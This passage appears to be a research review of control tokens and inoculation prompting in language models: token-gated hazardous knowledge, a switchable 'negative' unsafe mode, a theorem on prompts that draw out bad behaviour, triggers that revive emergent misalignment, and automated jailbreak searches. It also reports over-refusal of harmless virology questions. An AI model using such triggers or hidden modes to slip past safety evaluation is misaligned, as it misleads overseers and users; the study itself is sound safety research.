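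One plausible reason for the weak gating is that all these documents had the tag, so a model that ignored it could predict them nearly as well as one that used it. In conditional training, the label separates two kinds of text, and a model that ignores it has a higher loss. Lee and colleagues' fine-tuning provided a different contrast, between answering with the token and refusing without it.

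## What the model does when the token is switched

The 2023 experiments include no score for the bad mode, so the best evidence on what a retained mode can do comes from two later methods. Token Inoculation uses a token to control access to hazardous knowledge, and magic-token co-training uses one to control a harmful way of answering. Researchers tested both methods with and without the token.

### How Token Inoculation trains the gate

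In Token Inoculation, Lee and colleagues mark hazardous biology sentences with a new token, the inoculation token. The model first continues its pretraining on 5,000 biology documents that contain hazardous material, mixed with 10,000 Wikipedia documents. To decide which biology sentences to mark, the researchers drew up two keyword lists, one of laboratory techniques for altering organisms and one of clinical and public-health terms. They converted sentences matching each list into vectors (lists of numbers that represent meaning) and took the direction from the clinical average to the laboratory average. A sentence's hazard score is the cosine similarity between its vector and that direction. They put the token before the 40.5% of sentences that scored above 0.15.

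Fine-tuning then teaches the model two responses to the same questions. A language model generated 2,000 multiple-choice questions from the hazardous documents, and each appears in the training data with the inoculation token directly before its answer. Another 500 examples repeat some of these questions with a refusal and no token, so the token is the only cue for whether to answer or refuse. About 7,000 examples of ordinary conversation, everyday reasoning and school science keep the model useful.

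The main test is WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. Its creators removed sensitive operational information before publishing it. Lee and colleagues used the 166 virology questions in MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, as harmless questions on a related subject.

### Accuracy with and without the token

The table gives results for Qwen2.5-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. Every row except the first is for the model after Token Inoculation.

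| Condition | Hazardous biology: correct | Hazardous biology: refused | Virology: correct | Virology: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.2% | 0% | 53.6% | 0% |
| No token | 10.1% | 86.3% | 45.2% | 25.3% |
| Token supplied by the provider | 80.4% | 0% | 53.6% | 0% |
| Token typed by the user | 8.2% | 88.8% | 37.3% | 38.0% |
| Token typed, but split into ordinary tokens | 2.3% | 97.3% | 15.7% | 77.7% |

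Supplying the token restored the original model's accuracy and eliminated the refusals. The token also gated the ability to answer hazardous questions in two other models. Llama 3.1-8B answered 70.7% of these questions correctly with the token and 17.6% without it, compared with 69.8% before the training. Phi-4-14B answered 72.9% correctly with the token and 9.9% without it, compared with 75.8% before the training.

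The knowledge is also intact in the default mode. Without the token, Qwen refused 86.3% of the hazardous questions. It answered 10.1% of all the questions correctly, which is about 74% of the 13.7% it attempted. The low overall score therefore comes almost entirely from refusing. Accuracy without the token also depends on the prompt format, and it averaged 17.9% in the main comparison, which used plain-text prompts without chat markers.

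A multiple-choice letter carries little information, so Lee and colleagues also asked for written answers. Three language models checked each reply for details that could help someone create a biological hazard, and a reply counted as hazardous if any of the three flagged it. By this measure, 45.0% of the original model's replies were hazardous, compared with 6.9% of the trained model's replies without its token. On the 142 questions whose correct answers were hazardous, the figures were 88.7% and 8.5%.

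### Why the token's position matters

A user who typed the inoculation token into a question got slightly fewer correct answers than one who left it out. In a chat model, special markers separate the user's turn from the model's, and the token takes effect at the start of the model's turn. The serving stack (the provider's software between the user and the model) can put the token there, but anything the user types stays in the user's turn, where the model never learned to treat the token as permission to answer.

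Typing the token raised refusals on the harmless virology questions from 25.3% to 38.0%. One plausible reason is that the marking stage linked the token to hazardous text, so a question containing it looks more hazardous. But this can't be the whole explanation. When the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, didn't recognise the inoculation token, it broke the typed string into five ordinary pieces. The model hadn't been trained to treat those pieces as a hazard label, yet in its default mode it refused 77.7% of the virology questions, far more than a few stray characters should cause.

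Typing the token made Llama refuse almost everything, including 99.2% of general questions outside science. This doesn't expose any hazardous knowledge, but a model might stop answering harmless questions if it read a web page or document containing the token's text. Using a tokenizer without the token helped only partly, as Llama still refused 21.8% of the general questions.

The protection against users depends on the provider controlling the start of the reply. If a service let users write the opening of the model's answer and accepted the token there, they would get the 80.4% accuracy in the table. Lee and colleagues assume that users can't do this and have no access to the weights, which a later section considers.

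### The cost in harmless questions

In its default mode, Qwen refused 42 of the 166 virology questions, none of which the original model had refused. Correct answers fell by only 14, from 89 to 75, because the original model would have got some of the refused questions wrong. The drop in accuracy therefore understates the effect on a student or doctor, who would be refused one time in four. The model also refused 20.4% of general biology questions, but only 0.1% of questions outside science.

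Ordinary refusal training costs more. With plain-text prompts, a model trained on the same refusals but without the paired answers refused 97 of the virology questions, against 33 for Token Inoculation. (A later section covers an experiment on whether keeping the hazardous knowledge causes this more selective refusal.)

Some overlap may be unavoidable, because the model represents virology and hazardous biology similarly. When Lee and colleagues plotted the model's internal states for both sets of questions in two dimensions, 43% of the virology questions fell within the region that held 90% of the hazardous ones. With the token supplied, the refusals disappeared and virology accuracy returned to exactly its original level. The damage is therefore limited to the model's default behaviour, with no measurable loss of virology knowledge.

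### What the token changes inside the model

To see how the switch works, Lee and colleagues used the logit lens, a technique that converts a model's intermediate state into logits, the raw scores for each possible next token before they are turned into probabilities. They read the logits at layer 45 of 48 in Qwen, with and without the inoculation token.

The token lowered the score for "Sorry" by 5.5 and for "Cannot" by 4.7, and raised the score for "virus" by 2.5. Probabilities depend exponentially on these scores, so a drop of 5.5 makes a word about 245 times less likely relative to a word whose score stays the same. The token therefore makes the model less likely to begin a refusal and more likely to turn to the hazardous subject.

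These two effects seem to come from different stages of training. Lee and colleagues trained another version with the same fine-tuning but no marked sentences in the first stage. There, the token still lowered the score for "Cannot" by 4.2 but barely changed the score for "virus". Without the token, this version refused less strongly and answered 36.9% of the hazardous questions correctly with plain-text prompts, compared with 17.9% for the full method. They conclude that fine-tuning creates the refusal switch and that the earlier marking determines which subject it covers. The accuracy figures fit this account, although changes in a handful of words at one layer are only suggestive evidence about the mechanism.

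### Further refusal training

A provider might try to close the gap with more safety training. Lee and colleagues tested this on a version of the model that writes out its answers. They fine-tuned it to refuse jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get around safety training. Accuracy on the hazardous questions then fell from 5.3% to 1.3% without the inoculation token, but was 43.6% with it.

With the token, the model scored 43.6% on written answers, close to the original model's 42.7%. Both scores are well below the 80.4% in the table because written answers are harder than multiple choice. The extra training therefore made the default mode safer and left the retained mode almost unchanged, probably because none of the new refusal examples included the token. The model could learn to refuse without changing what it does when the token is present.

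An evaluator who saw only the default mode would record a clear improvement, from 5.3% to 1.3%, and miss the behaviour that the token could still bring out. More refusal training without the token is unlikely to remove the retained mode, though only a single extra round was tested and the effect of much longer training is unknown.

Lee and colleagues gave the same extra training to a model that had learned only to refuse. It scored 0.6% without the token and 0.5% with it, so the token doesn't act as a switch for that model, which had never learned a use for it. The model may still have the knowledge despite these low scores.

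### Magic-token co-training

Token Inoculation gates the answers to one kind of question. Si, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Switchable Safety Control in LLMs via Magic-Token-Guided Co-Training*, gate a general way of responding to risky requests. Their model has three modes:

- **Positive:** the model gives a lawful, constructive answer, which may redirect the request.
- **Negative:** the model does what the user asks without safety limits. The developers intended this mode for their own testing.
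- **Refusing:** the model declines.

The researchers generated the training examples with Qwen3-8B, the open model they later fine-tuned. For each of about 11,000 English prompts, it wrote one response of each of the three kinds. The researchers put a different "magic token" in the system prompt (the provider's hidden instructions) for each kind and trained the model on all three together. Each magic token is a random eight-character string that works as a control token but consists of ordinary vocabulary items.

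Si and colleagues then ran the English model on five sets of test prompts in each mode and sorted the responses with their own automatic classifier. The table shows averages over the five sets.

| Mode requested | Positive answers | Negative answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 95.8% | 0.6% | 3.6% |
| Negative | 31.8% | 67.8% | 0.4% |
| Refusing | 11.4% | 0.0% | 88.6% |

The model rarely showed the negative behaviour in the other modes. Even on jailbreak prompts, only 3% of its answers in the positive mode were negative. It switched to the negative mode much less reliably, and almost a third of its answers in that mode were still positive.

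### Why the switch was incomplete

Some of the test prompts are harmless, so a model can answer them fully without saying anything risky. The share of negative answers was 87% on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, but only 50% on XSTest, in which 250 of the 450 prompts are safe. These results therefore don't show that a third of the harmful behaviour is missing.

Si and colleagues looked at XSTest more closely and found negative answers to 71% of its 200 unsafe prompts. They say that most of the positive answers were to safe prompts, and they describe the negative mode as sensitive to context. But their figures also imply a good deal of unnecessary harm. Half of the 450 answers, or 225, were negative, and only 142 of those were to unsafe prompts. That leaves about 83 negative answers to the 250 safe prompts, or roughly a third.

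Classifier error is unlikely to explain the other 29% of the unsafe prompts, since the researchers checked 2,540 of the classifier's labels by hand and found 97.5% of them correct. The training examples are a more likely cause. Qwen3-8B already had safety training when it wrote the negative responses, so some of them may have been mild. The instructions also told it to answer harmless requests normally. If the negative examples included harmless answers, a model that learned them perfectly would write harmless answers after the negative token too. As with the strict threshold in the 2023 experiments, how bad the model's output is after the negative token depends on the text that followed that token in training.

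The 67.8% therefore measures the model's tendency under one instruction, and may understate its ability. It also can't be compared directly with the near-complete switch in Token Inoculation, where the model only had to stop refusing and choose a letter. The negative mode had to write a full harmful answer.

### A wrong token or none

Si and colleagues also tested the model with a random string in place of the magic token, and with no system prompt. They used a version trained in English and Chinese, and scored each answer 100 if it was safe and constructive, 50 if it was a refusal and 0 if it was unsafe. On the English tests, the average was 97.5 with the positive token, 94.0 with no system prompt and 90.8 with a random string. The original Qwen3-8B scored 78.3. These tests covered an attacker who guesses the token wrongly, but not one who has learned the real negative token.

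They attribute the safe default to habits inherited from Qwen3-8B, but the default was much safer than Qwen3-8B itself, so those habits can't be the full explanation. The default also doesn't look like an average of the three modes. Averaging the rows of the table above gives 46.3% positive answers and 30.9% refusals, for a score of about 62, though the comparison is rough because the table comes from the English-only model. Some of the positive training must have carried over to prompts without a token, while little of the negative training did.

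Si and colleagues also claim that the magic tokens create a "Safety Alignment Margin", a separation between the modes in the scores for the first word of the answer. On a scale from −1 to 1, where higher means more separate groups, their model scored 0.131 and the original model 0.033. However, they measured their model across all three modes and the original only in its single normal mode. A model given three different instructions should show some extra separation, and 0.131 is still low on this scale. The result is consistent with the token affecting the answer from its first word, but it is weak evidence that the model is more robust.

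The researchers decided not to release this model because of its negative mode. They instead released a variant, TinyR1-Safety-8B, with that mode disabled and a new "adhere" mode for general assistance. *Beyond Static Alignment* (Si, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up paper by the same team, reports that switching this variant from positive to adhere reduced its share of safe responses from 96.7% to 62.4%, below the original Qwen3-8B's 70.8%. Even a mode meant to be helpful can therefore be less safe than the starting model. The paper also criticises using one mode for a whole deployment, because a medical chatbot, for example, should discuss drugs but refuse to help make weapons.

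### How a model can switch itself

So far, the provider or the user has supplied the token. A model can also generate the token itself if its training includes predicting the labels, as in the 2023 method.

If the model generates the later tokens itself, the effect of starting with the good token would quickly disappear. If the labels in the toxicity data were independent of one another, a perfect learner that had just finished a good sentence would begin the next one with the bad token about 94% of the time, as often as it would at the start of a text when given no token. Clean sentences tend to occur together, so the real rate would be lower, but the good token at the start would still guarantee only one good sentence. An insult would also make the bad token more likely, which would in turn make further insults more likely.

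This is why Korbak and colleagues blocked the bad token during generation. Blocking it scales up the rest of the probabilities, so that every other token v gets

p′(v) = p(v) / (1 − p(bad))

In prose, the good token was blocked as well as the bad one. A perfect learner would give the two tokens about 99% of the probability at the start of a new sentence, so blocking them scales up the remaining 1% about a hundredfold. The model can still infer from an insult that more insults are likely, but it can no longer generate the bad token and then be influenced by it. The software that runs the model does the blocking, so anyone who runs the model with different software can leave it out.

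In Token Inoculation, Lee and colleagues address this problem during training by leaving the inoculation token out of the loss. This is especially important for their method because the token works at the start of the reply, so a model that began its reply by generating the token would trigger the undesirable behaviour itself. Training on other tokens also makes the inoculation token slightly less likely, since raising the probability of one token lowers the others. This doesn't guarantee a probability of zero, so a provider could still block the token. The disadvantage of leaving the token out of the loss is that its probability is no longer a trained estimate of whether the text is turning bad. A later section discusses using that estimate to detect bad output.

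Si and colleagues compute the loss only on the response, so their model doesn't learn to write the magic tokens that appear in the system prompt either. But since each magic token is a string of ordinary vocabulary items, a provider couldn't block one by setting a single probability to zero.

A more thorough option is to delete the token after training. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) train a new token to stand for an undesired behaviour, partly by having the model use it to name that behaviour in examples, so the model learns to write the token. Every token has an input row, the numbers that represent the token in the text the model reads, and an output row, which the model uses to calculate the token's probability. Africa and Holmes remove both rows before deployment, so the model can neither read nor generate the token. They describe the behaviour as hidden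 rather than deleted, because the rest of the model still contains it.

All these measures apply to one token, but a model can also describe its situation in ordinary words. O'Brien and colleagues chose a new token for their inoculation experiments partly because a developer can stop the model from generating it and so from placing itself in the unsafe context. Yet after reinforcement learning with that token in the prompt, their models spontaneously described their own state with the word "quarantine", which was also part of the token's name.

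## Ordinary text that has the effect of the bad token

A provider can block the bad token, but not every piece of text that has the same effect. The model also responds to context, so a prompt that resembles the bad training text can bring out the bad mode without any control token. Anything in the input that does this, by design or by accident, is a trigger. In one experiment, asking for the answer as a Python string brought out the bad mode.

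### A theorem about long prompts

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, worked out how long a prompt needs to be to have this effect. They write the model's distribution over texts as a mixture of two components:

P(s) = α · P₋(s) + (1 − α) · P₊(s)

P₋ is the bad component, P₊ is the good one, and α is the weight of the bad component before the model has read anything. The mixture covers whole texts, so a single component accounts for a text from beginning to end. Bayes' rule then gives the weight of the bad component after a prompt s:

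w(s) = α · P₋(s) / [ α · P₋(s) + (1 − α) · P₊(s) ]

If the prompt is much more likely under the bad component than under the good one, w(s) approaches 1, however small α was.

The theorem requires the components to stay distinguishable. In a text generated by the bad component, each new sentence must on average provide more than β nats of evidence for that component, however long the text already is. One nat means that the sentence is e (about 2.7) times as likely under the bad component as under the good one. In symbols, the average of KL( P₋(· | s) ‖ P₊(· | s) ) over texts s from the bad component must exceed β at every length.

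The bad component must also stay bad. Wolf and colleagues rate each sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) on some behaviour, and after any prompt the component's average rating must be at most γ, a negative number.

If both conditions hold, then for any small ε there is a prompt of about

(1/β) · [ log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4 ]

sentences after which the whole model's average rating is below γ + ε. The proof constructs the prompt by sampling sentences from the bad component itself.

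### A worked example

Suppose the bad component starts with a weight of 0.001 and each sentence of the prompt adds exactly one nat of evidence. After n sentences, the odds in favour of the bad component are

w / (1 − w) = (0.001 / 0.999) · eⁿ

| Sentences in the prompt | Weight of the bad component |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.7% |
| 4 | 5.2% |
| 6 | 28.8% |
| 7 | 52.3% |
| 10 | 95.7% |

Seven sentences bring the weight past one half. The theorem's formula gives 10.6, so it takes eleven sentences to bring the model's average rating within 0.1 of γ.

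Making the bad component rarer helps little, because the number of sentences needed depends on the logarithm of α. At one nat per sentence, a component with an initial weight of one in a million passes one half after fourteen sentences. Tagging only harmful text also helps little. In the earlier example, it reduced the harmful share of the untagged text from 5% to about 0.52%, which raises the number of sentences needed from three to six.

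Other safeguards also increase the length of prompt needed to produce bad behaviour, but they don't make such a prompt impossible. If the provider samples 100 replies and keeps the best one, this adds log(100)/β to the formula, or about five sentences in this example. Hidden instructions to behave well raise the required length roughly in proportion to their own length. In a conversation, the model's good replies count as evidence for the good component, so the user must add more text to outweigh them.

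Wolf and colleagues estimated realistic values using Llama 2 13B chat. They fine-tuned a copy to show bad behaviour, then gave the original model prompts that the copy had written. Across two behaviours, they estimated initial weights between e⁻¹⁸ (about one in 66 million) and e⁻³⁰, but each sentence provided between 5 and 20 nats. On one behaviour, about three sentences misaligned the chat model. The copy was a stand-in for a real component of the model, so these numbers are rough, but they suggest one nat per sentence is a cautious assumption.

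### How far the premises hold

The theorem allows prompts of any length, but a real model has a limited context length. This limit offers little protection by itself. If each sentence adds one nat of evidence for the bad component, a limit of 1,000 sentences would keep that component's weight below one half only if its initial weight were below about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

Whether the evidence keeps accumulating matters much more. Suppose the first sentence provides one nat and each later sentence provides half as much as the one before, perhaps because the sentences repeat one another. The total then never exceeds two nats, and the bad component in the worked example stays below about 0.7%. Wolf and colleagues extend their theorem to evidence that fades slowly, but its conclusion would fail if the total evidence had a low enough limit.

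Refusal training could impose such a ceiling. It shows the model many conversations in which a user writes something hateful and the assistant declines to join in. Hateful text in the user's turn then becomes common under both components, so it provides little evidence about which one will produce the reply. However, Wolf and colleagues found a hint of the opposite. They estimated that each sentence provided about five times as much evidence in the chat model trained on human preferences as in the same model before that training. They conjecture that such training may make bad behaviour rarer but easier to distinguish.

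The theorem's easiest premise to meet is that the model is a mixture, since anyone can sort the sources of its training text into two groups and call them components. The premise that one component stays bad after every prompt is harder to meet. The bad mode of the 2023 toxicity model probably doesn't meet it, because its output is mostly harmless. The theorem is more worrying for a model whose bad token marks only the worst text.

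A real network also may not follow Bayes' rule. It might give too much weight to recent sentences, or respond to a superficial feature that provides no evidence. The Llama 2 results fit the formula reasonably well, but they cover only two behaviours in one family of models.

The theorem explains why a good token at the start can't guarantee good text in conditional training. Documents in the training data mix good and bad segments, so a document that opens with a good sentence may still turn bad, and a prompt can make it seem that the document has already done so. This fits the earlier finding that some prompts could still make the 2023 model produce toxic text under its good token.

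The theorem shows only that a suitable prompt exists. Finding it might require a search, which the next section covers. Whether harmless prompts can bring out bad behaviour by accident is an empirical question.

### Conditional misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave on unrelated subjects, for example by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. This is called emergent misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of preventing it and found that the misbehaviour often returned when a prompt resembled the training data.

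In their main experiment on mixed data, they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. They then asked the models eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, such as what the model would wish for. They asked these questions both without a system prompt and with a coding-style prompt that told the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string.

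When 20% of the training data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time with the coding-style prompt, and GPT-4.1 did so 31.2% of the time. In the standard test, which omits that prompt, the rates stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1 at every proportion of insecure code up to 90%.

This data had no added control token, but its format had the same effect. All the code examples were insecure and all the conversations were benign, so the appearance of code perfectly predicted which kind of answer came next. The amount of bad data mattered less than one might expect. Raising the share of insecure code from 20% to 90% increased GPT-4o's rate under the coding-style prompt only from 22.3% to 25.0%, and GPT-4.1's from 31.2% to 43.3%. The mixture formula roughly predicts this, since strong evidence for one component makes its initial weight less important. On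 some questions, though, the rate peaked at an intermediate mix and then fell, which the formula doesn't explain.

The formula also doesn't explain why the misbehaviour was so broad. A perfect learner that recognised the format would write insecure code, because insecure code followed that format in training. The real models gave misaligned answers to questions about wishes and making money. They had learned something more general than the training examples, and whether they showed any of it depended on the format.

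A topic can also act as a trigger. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned models on recipes in which the fish dishes contained poison and all the others were safe. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. For a question about making a quick buck, the rate rose from zero to 4.3% when the question mentioned the maritime industry.

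Training on good data after the insecure code reduced misaligned answers much more than mixing the two. GPT-4o fine-tuned on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 helpful conversations gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time under the coding-style prompt, compared with 22.3% after training on mixed data. The 0.41% was still about ten times its rate without the prompt. The remaining misaligned answers were concentrated in two of the eight questions, so the average understates the rate on those two.

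### Inoculation prompts compared with control tokens

Developers sometimes deliberately use ordinary words in the training data to gate a behaviour. In inoculation prompting, they ask for an undesired behaviour during training so that the model doesn't show it when the request is absent. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) do this in *Inoculation Prompting* by adding a short system prompt to the fine-tuning examples. In their toy experiment, every training answer is in Spanish and in capital letters. If the training prompt asks for one of these traits, the model shows less of that trait later, without the prompt, but keeps the other.

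Like the bad token, the inoculation prompt accompanies undesirable text in training and is missing in normal use. But the two methods differ in several ways:

| | Bad token | Inoculation prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning before training | None | Already asks for the behaviour |
| Contrasting examples | Good text under the good token | Usually none |
| Intended effect | The model learns bad text under the token | The model has less need to learn the behaviour |
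| Blocking it at use | One vocabulary item | Many possible wordings |

Inoculation can work as intended only if the words in the prompt already mean something to the model. If the prompt already makes the model misbehave, the training examples contain less that is new, so training should change the model's general behaviour less. An ideal inoculation would therefore prevent some of the learning, whereas conditional training teaches the bad mode in full.

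Inoculation can fail when the model refuses to follow the inoculation prompt. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) tried to inoculate a safety-trained model against hate speech, but the model refused to produce hate speech when prompted, and the inoculation failed. A control token doesn't have this problem, because the model learns its meaning during training.

An inoculation prompt controls the undesired behaviour less precisely because the training data has no contrasting examples. The same prompt precedes every example, as the tag does in Nutter and colleagues' experiment, so nothing in the data indicates where the behaviour should stop. Researchers call it leakage when an inoculated model shows the undesired behaviour under prompts that don't ask for it.

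### Triggers left by inoculation

Dubiński and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 against insecure code, using "You are a malicious, evil assistant" as the training prompt. The resulting models were much safer without a system prompt, but harmless prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" brought back misaligned answers, at rates of up to 31% depending on the prompt. The harmless prompts had no such effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on a version trained on secure code.

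Their strangest results came from a dataset that gives a model the persona of Adolf Hitler. It contains 90 harmless-looking personal questions with answers that match Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format, along with 3,000 ordinary examples. Models trained on it without inoculation gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used that format.

Dubiński and colleagues trained ten models with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". This nearly eliminated the Hitler persona in most of them when the prompt was removed, but failed in one, which they left out of later tests. Restoring the prompt raised the persona's rate to nearly 100%, much higher than without inoculation. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought the persona back at substantial rates. With "When roleplaying, be funny!", the rate ranged from 0%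 to 90% across models.

An instruction with the opposite meaning can share most of its words with the original, and the models seem to have responded partly to the wording. A developer who writes "never do X" in a system prompt could therefore bring out X. But with a different inoculation prompt, about answering as a well-known twentieth-century person might, the persona returned only under very similar prompts.

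Most of these experiments used off-policy data, meaning answers that the model being trained had not written. Dubiński and colleagues also tested on-policy data, obviously false answers to trivia questions that the model itself wrote under the inoculation prompt. When they restored the exact inoculation prompt after training, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned replies to unrelated questions 11.6% of the time if it had trained on its own answers and 21.6% if it had trained on another model's. With on-policy data, they observed no misalignment under a harmless variant of the prompt or one with the opposite meaning. On-policy data also helped DeepSeek-V3.1, a large open model, but not the smaller Qwen3-32B.

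Including reasoning traces, the working a model writes before its answer, in the training data also helped. Under the exact inoculation prompt, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 18.4% of the time after training on answers written without reasoning, but 3.1% of the time after training on answers with full reasoning traces. Training on this second set of answers with the reasoning removed gave a rate of 6.3%, so the traces themselves account only for the fall from 6.3% to 3.1%. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that the traces help by giving a harmless explanation for the false answer, such as that the user asked for one.

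These results may explain why inoculation works well in practice. Anthropic reported that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in production reinforcement learning, which probably used on-policy data and included reasoning. However, Anthropic measured this without the inoculation prompt, so the figure doesn't measure how the models behave when something resembling the prompt appears.

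### Arbitrary patterns as gates

If inoculation worked only by making bad behaviour unsurprising, an irrelevant prompt should have no effect. Riché and Warncke (2026) tested this in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* by training models with fixed prompts such as "Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise". They call it conditionalization when a model shows a learned trait much more strongly with a particular pattern in the prompt than without it.

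When Riché and Warncke used an irrelevant prompt while teaching a model pairs of traits, such as writing in French and being playful, removing the prompt after training suppressed some traits partly or fully. In another experiment, one irrelevant prompt significantly reduced the emergent misalignment caused by training on insecure code. Even replacing a model's default system prompt with "You are a helpful assistant" after training reduced it. But in the experiment with Spanish and capital letters, irrelevant prompts made both traits generalise better. Most results come from a single training run per condition.

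Any consistent pattern in the training data can therefore come to control whether a behaviour appears, though not every pattern will. Conditional training relies on this, since its control tokens start with no meaning. With inoculation prompts, the same effect can be a problem because it also makes traits the developer wants to keep depend on the prompt. Riché and Warncke reduced the effect by using thousands of rewordings of the inoculation prompt. This often restored the desired trait but usually brought back some of the undesired one too.

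A 2026 experiment examined the internal states of inoculated models to see whether they had learned the bad behaviour. It used Qwen2.5-14B, fine-tuned on bad medical advice under different system prompts. To measure misalignment without relying on the model's answers, the experimenter subtracted the original model's average internal state from that of a misaligned model, which gave a direction in the model's internal space. Removing this direction reduced the misaligned model's rate of bad answers from 24.9% to 3.9%, while removing a random direction of the same size reduced it only to 21.1%.

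Without their training prompts, the inoculated models were at least as far from the misaligned model along this direction as a model trained on correct medical advice. With the prompts restored, they moved about halfway back towards the misaligned model, whether the prompt called the assistant evil or stated an irrelevant fact. The training had evidently left something in the models that the prompt could switch on. The direction is an imperfect measure, though, because even training on correct medical advice moved the model a long way along it.

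The kind of prompt did affect which triggers remained. With the "evil" prompt restored, the inoculated model gave misaligned answers 36.8% of the time, no more often than the original model under the same prompt (39.7%). The model trained with irrelevant facts, such as "Iceland has no mosquitoes at all", gave misaligned answers 22.6% of the time when those facts were restored, compared with 0.2% for the original model. New facts about the Sahara or pianos triggered misaligned answers almost as often, while the original model gave none in response to them.

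An irrelevant prompt may therefore be the more dangerous choice, since real system prompts contain many plain facts, such as the date or a product's features. This evidence comes from one model and one dataset. A relevant prompt isn't reliably safe either, since Dubiński and colleagues found that harmless text could trigger the bad behaviour in a GPT-4.1 model inoculated with an "evil" prompt.

### Stratified inoculation prompting

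One remedy is to supply the missing contrast. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) does this with stratified inoculation prompting, which trains on a small number of clean examples that show the desired trait without the undesired one. These examples get varied prompts that don't ask for the undesired trait, while all other examples keep the inoculation prompt. The varied prompts include general instructions to be helpful, unrelated facts, requests for the opposite behaviour and instructions to reject the inoculation prompt.

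In the main version, clean examples make up 5% of the data but are repeated so that they make up 25% of training. Dymkiewicz and colleagues tested the method on six pairs of traits, using models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The table shows how strongly each model expressed the undesired trait, from 0 to 100, under prompts that didn't request it.

| Undesired trait | Standard inoculation | Stratified inoculation | Clean examples only |
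|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (excessive agreement) | 50.7 | 25.3 | 21.2 |
| Capital letters | 31.1 | 5.2 | 2.7 |
| Poetic style | 21.0 | 14.1 | 17.1 |
| Dangerous sports advice | 62.5 | 31.6 | 30.1 |
| Harmful financial advice | 79.1 | 28.6 | 3.9 |
| Dangerous medical advice | 72.9 | 29.7 | 19.7 |

Average leakage fell from 52.9 to 22.4, compared with 15.8 for models trained only on clean examples, a method that needs twenty times as many distinct clean examples. Some of the remaining scores reflect how the models behaved before training. For instance, the original model in the sycophancy test already scored 27.8 under a standard prompt. The clearest remaining leakage was in financial advice, where the most harmful answers came from prompts such as "You give thorough financial advice," which had the same structure as the inoculation prompt.

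Emergent misalignment also fell, from 28.5% to 12.6% for financial advice, from 11.0% to 2.1% for sports and from 29.3% to 10.6% for medicine. The models usually retained more of the desired trait too. In the test with capital letters, for example, the score for answering in French rose from 52.9 to 71.2. The exception was financial advice, where use of the desired technical terms fell from 87.9 to 80.1.

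The varied prompts account for much of the improvement. With each clean example used only once, average leakage was about 53 when all the examples had the inoculation prompt, 43 when the clean ones had a single neutral prompt, and 35 when the clean ones had varied prompts. Repeating the clean examples reduced average leakage to 22.

The method depends on the clean examples being free of the undesired trait. When Dymkiewicz and colleagues replaced 5% of them with examples that showed the trait, average leakage rose from 22.4 to 29.7. At 50%, it reached 58.9, worse than with standard inoculation. The opposite mistake, putting clean answers under the inoculation prompt, barely affected leakage. These results suggest using a strict threshold for the good token when training with control tokens, as in the 2023 experiments, but no one has repeated this test on a model pretrained with control tokens.

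Training on some clean answers under the inoculation prompt also weakens it as a trigger. Replacing up to half of the bad answers with clean ones reduced the undesired trait under that prompt roughly in proportion, as the mixture formula predicts for a control token, but substantial bad behaviour remained.

Other methods avoid relying on a prompt or add training to correct its side effects. Riché and colleagues train a separate adapter to produce the undesired trait, attach it while the model learns its task, and then discard it. The simplest version of this method left fewer and much weaker triggers than inoculation prompting, but it also preserved less of the desired trait. Consistency training teaches a model to respond the same way to different versions of a prompt. Gautam and Shah, in *Sealing Conditional Misalignment in Inoculation Prompting with Consistency Training*, report that it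 reduces the misalignment left by inoculation with few resources.

A developer can also make the trigger easier to block. Dymkiewicz and colleagues added a password to the inoculation prompt for the bad examples, and put a wrong password or none before the clean ones. The correct password then brought out much more of the undesired trait than any wrong or altered password they tried. In an earlier account of the work, they also used one of Llama 3.1's reserved tokens as the password, and it worked about as well as a rare word. A provider could strip such a token from users' messages, much as it would control the token in Token Inoculation. But in some tests, the password brought out part of the undesired trait even under a neutral prompt.

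## Attacks by users and by holders of the weights

Ordinary text can trigger a bad mode by accident, but some people will try to trigger it on purpose. Their chances of success depend on what they control. Most users control only the text of their requests. Some can also choose the tokens that reach the model, such as by writing the start of its reply. Anyone with a copy of the weights (the numbers that training produced) can give the model any input, change the software around it and train it further.

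### Attacks through the text of a request

In 2023, Korbak and colleagues tested their models against an automated attacker. They began with a pool of prompts written by people and scored how bad each model's responses were. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, then wrote new prompts based on those that had drawn the worst responses. The researchers ran this search for ten rounds and repeated it ten times for every model and task.

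On toxicity and personal information, the conditionally trained models scored up to ten times better than the standard ones, even after ten rounds. Filtering did about as well. Unlikelihood training was the most robust method on toxicity but the least robust on personal information. Its advantage on toxicity also held on a fixed set of difficult prompts, so it wasn't an artefact of the search.

However, no method stopped the attacker. Scores kept rising for every method, with no clear plateau by the tenth round. Wolf and colleagues' theorem gives one reason to expect this, since it implies that some prompt will bring out the bad mode if the model fits the theorem's assumptions. A longer search would probably have produced worse output.

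The tenfold advantage is also an average over every prompt in the pool, including the ones that failed. An attacker would keep only the best prompts, and for the most effective toxicity prompts the advantage was sixfold.

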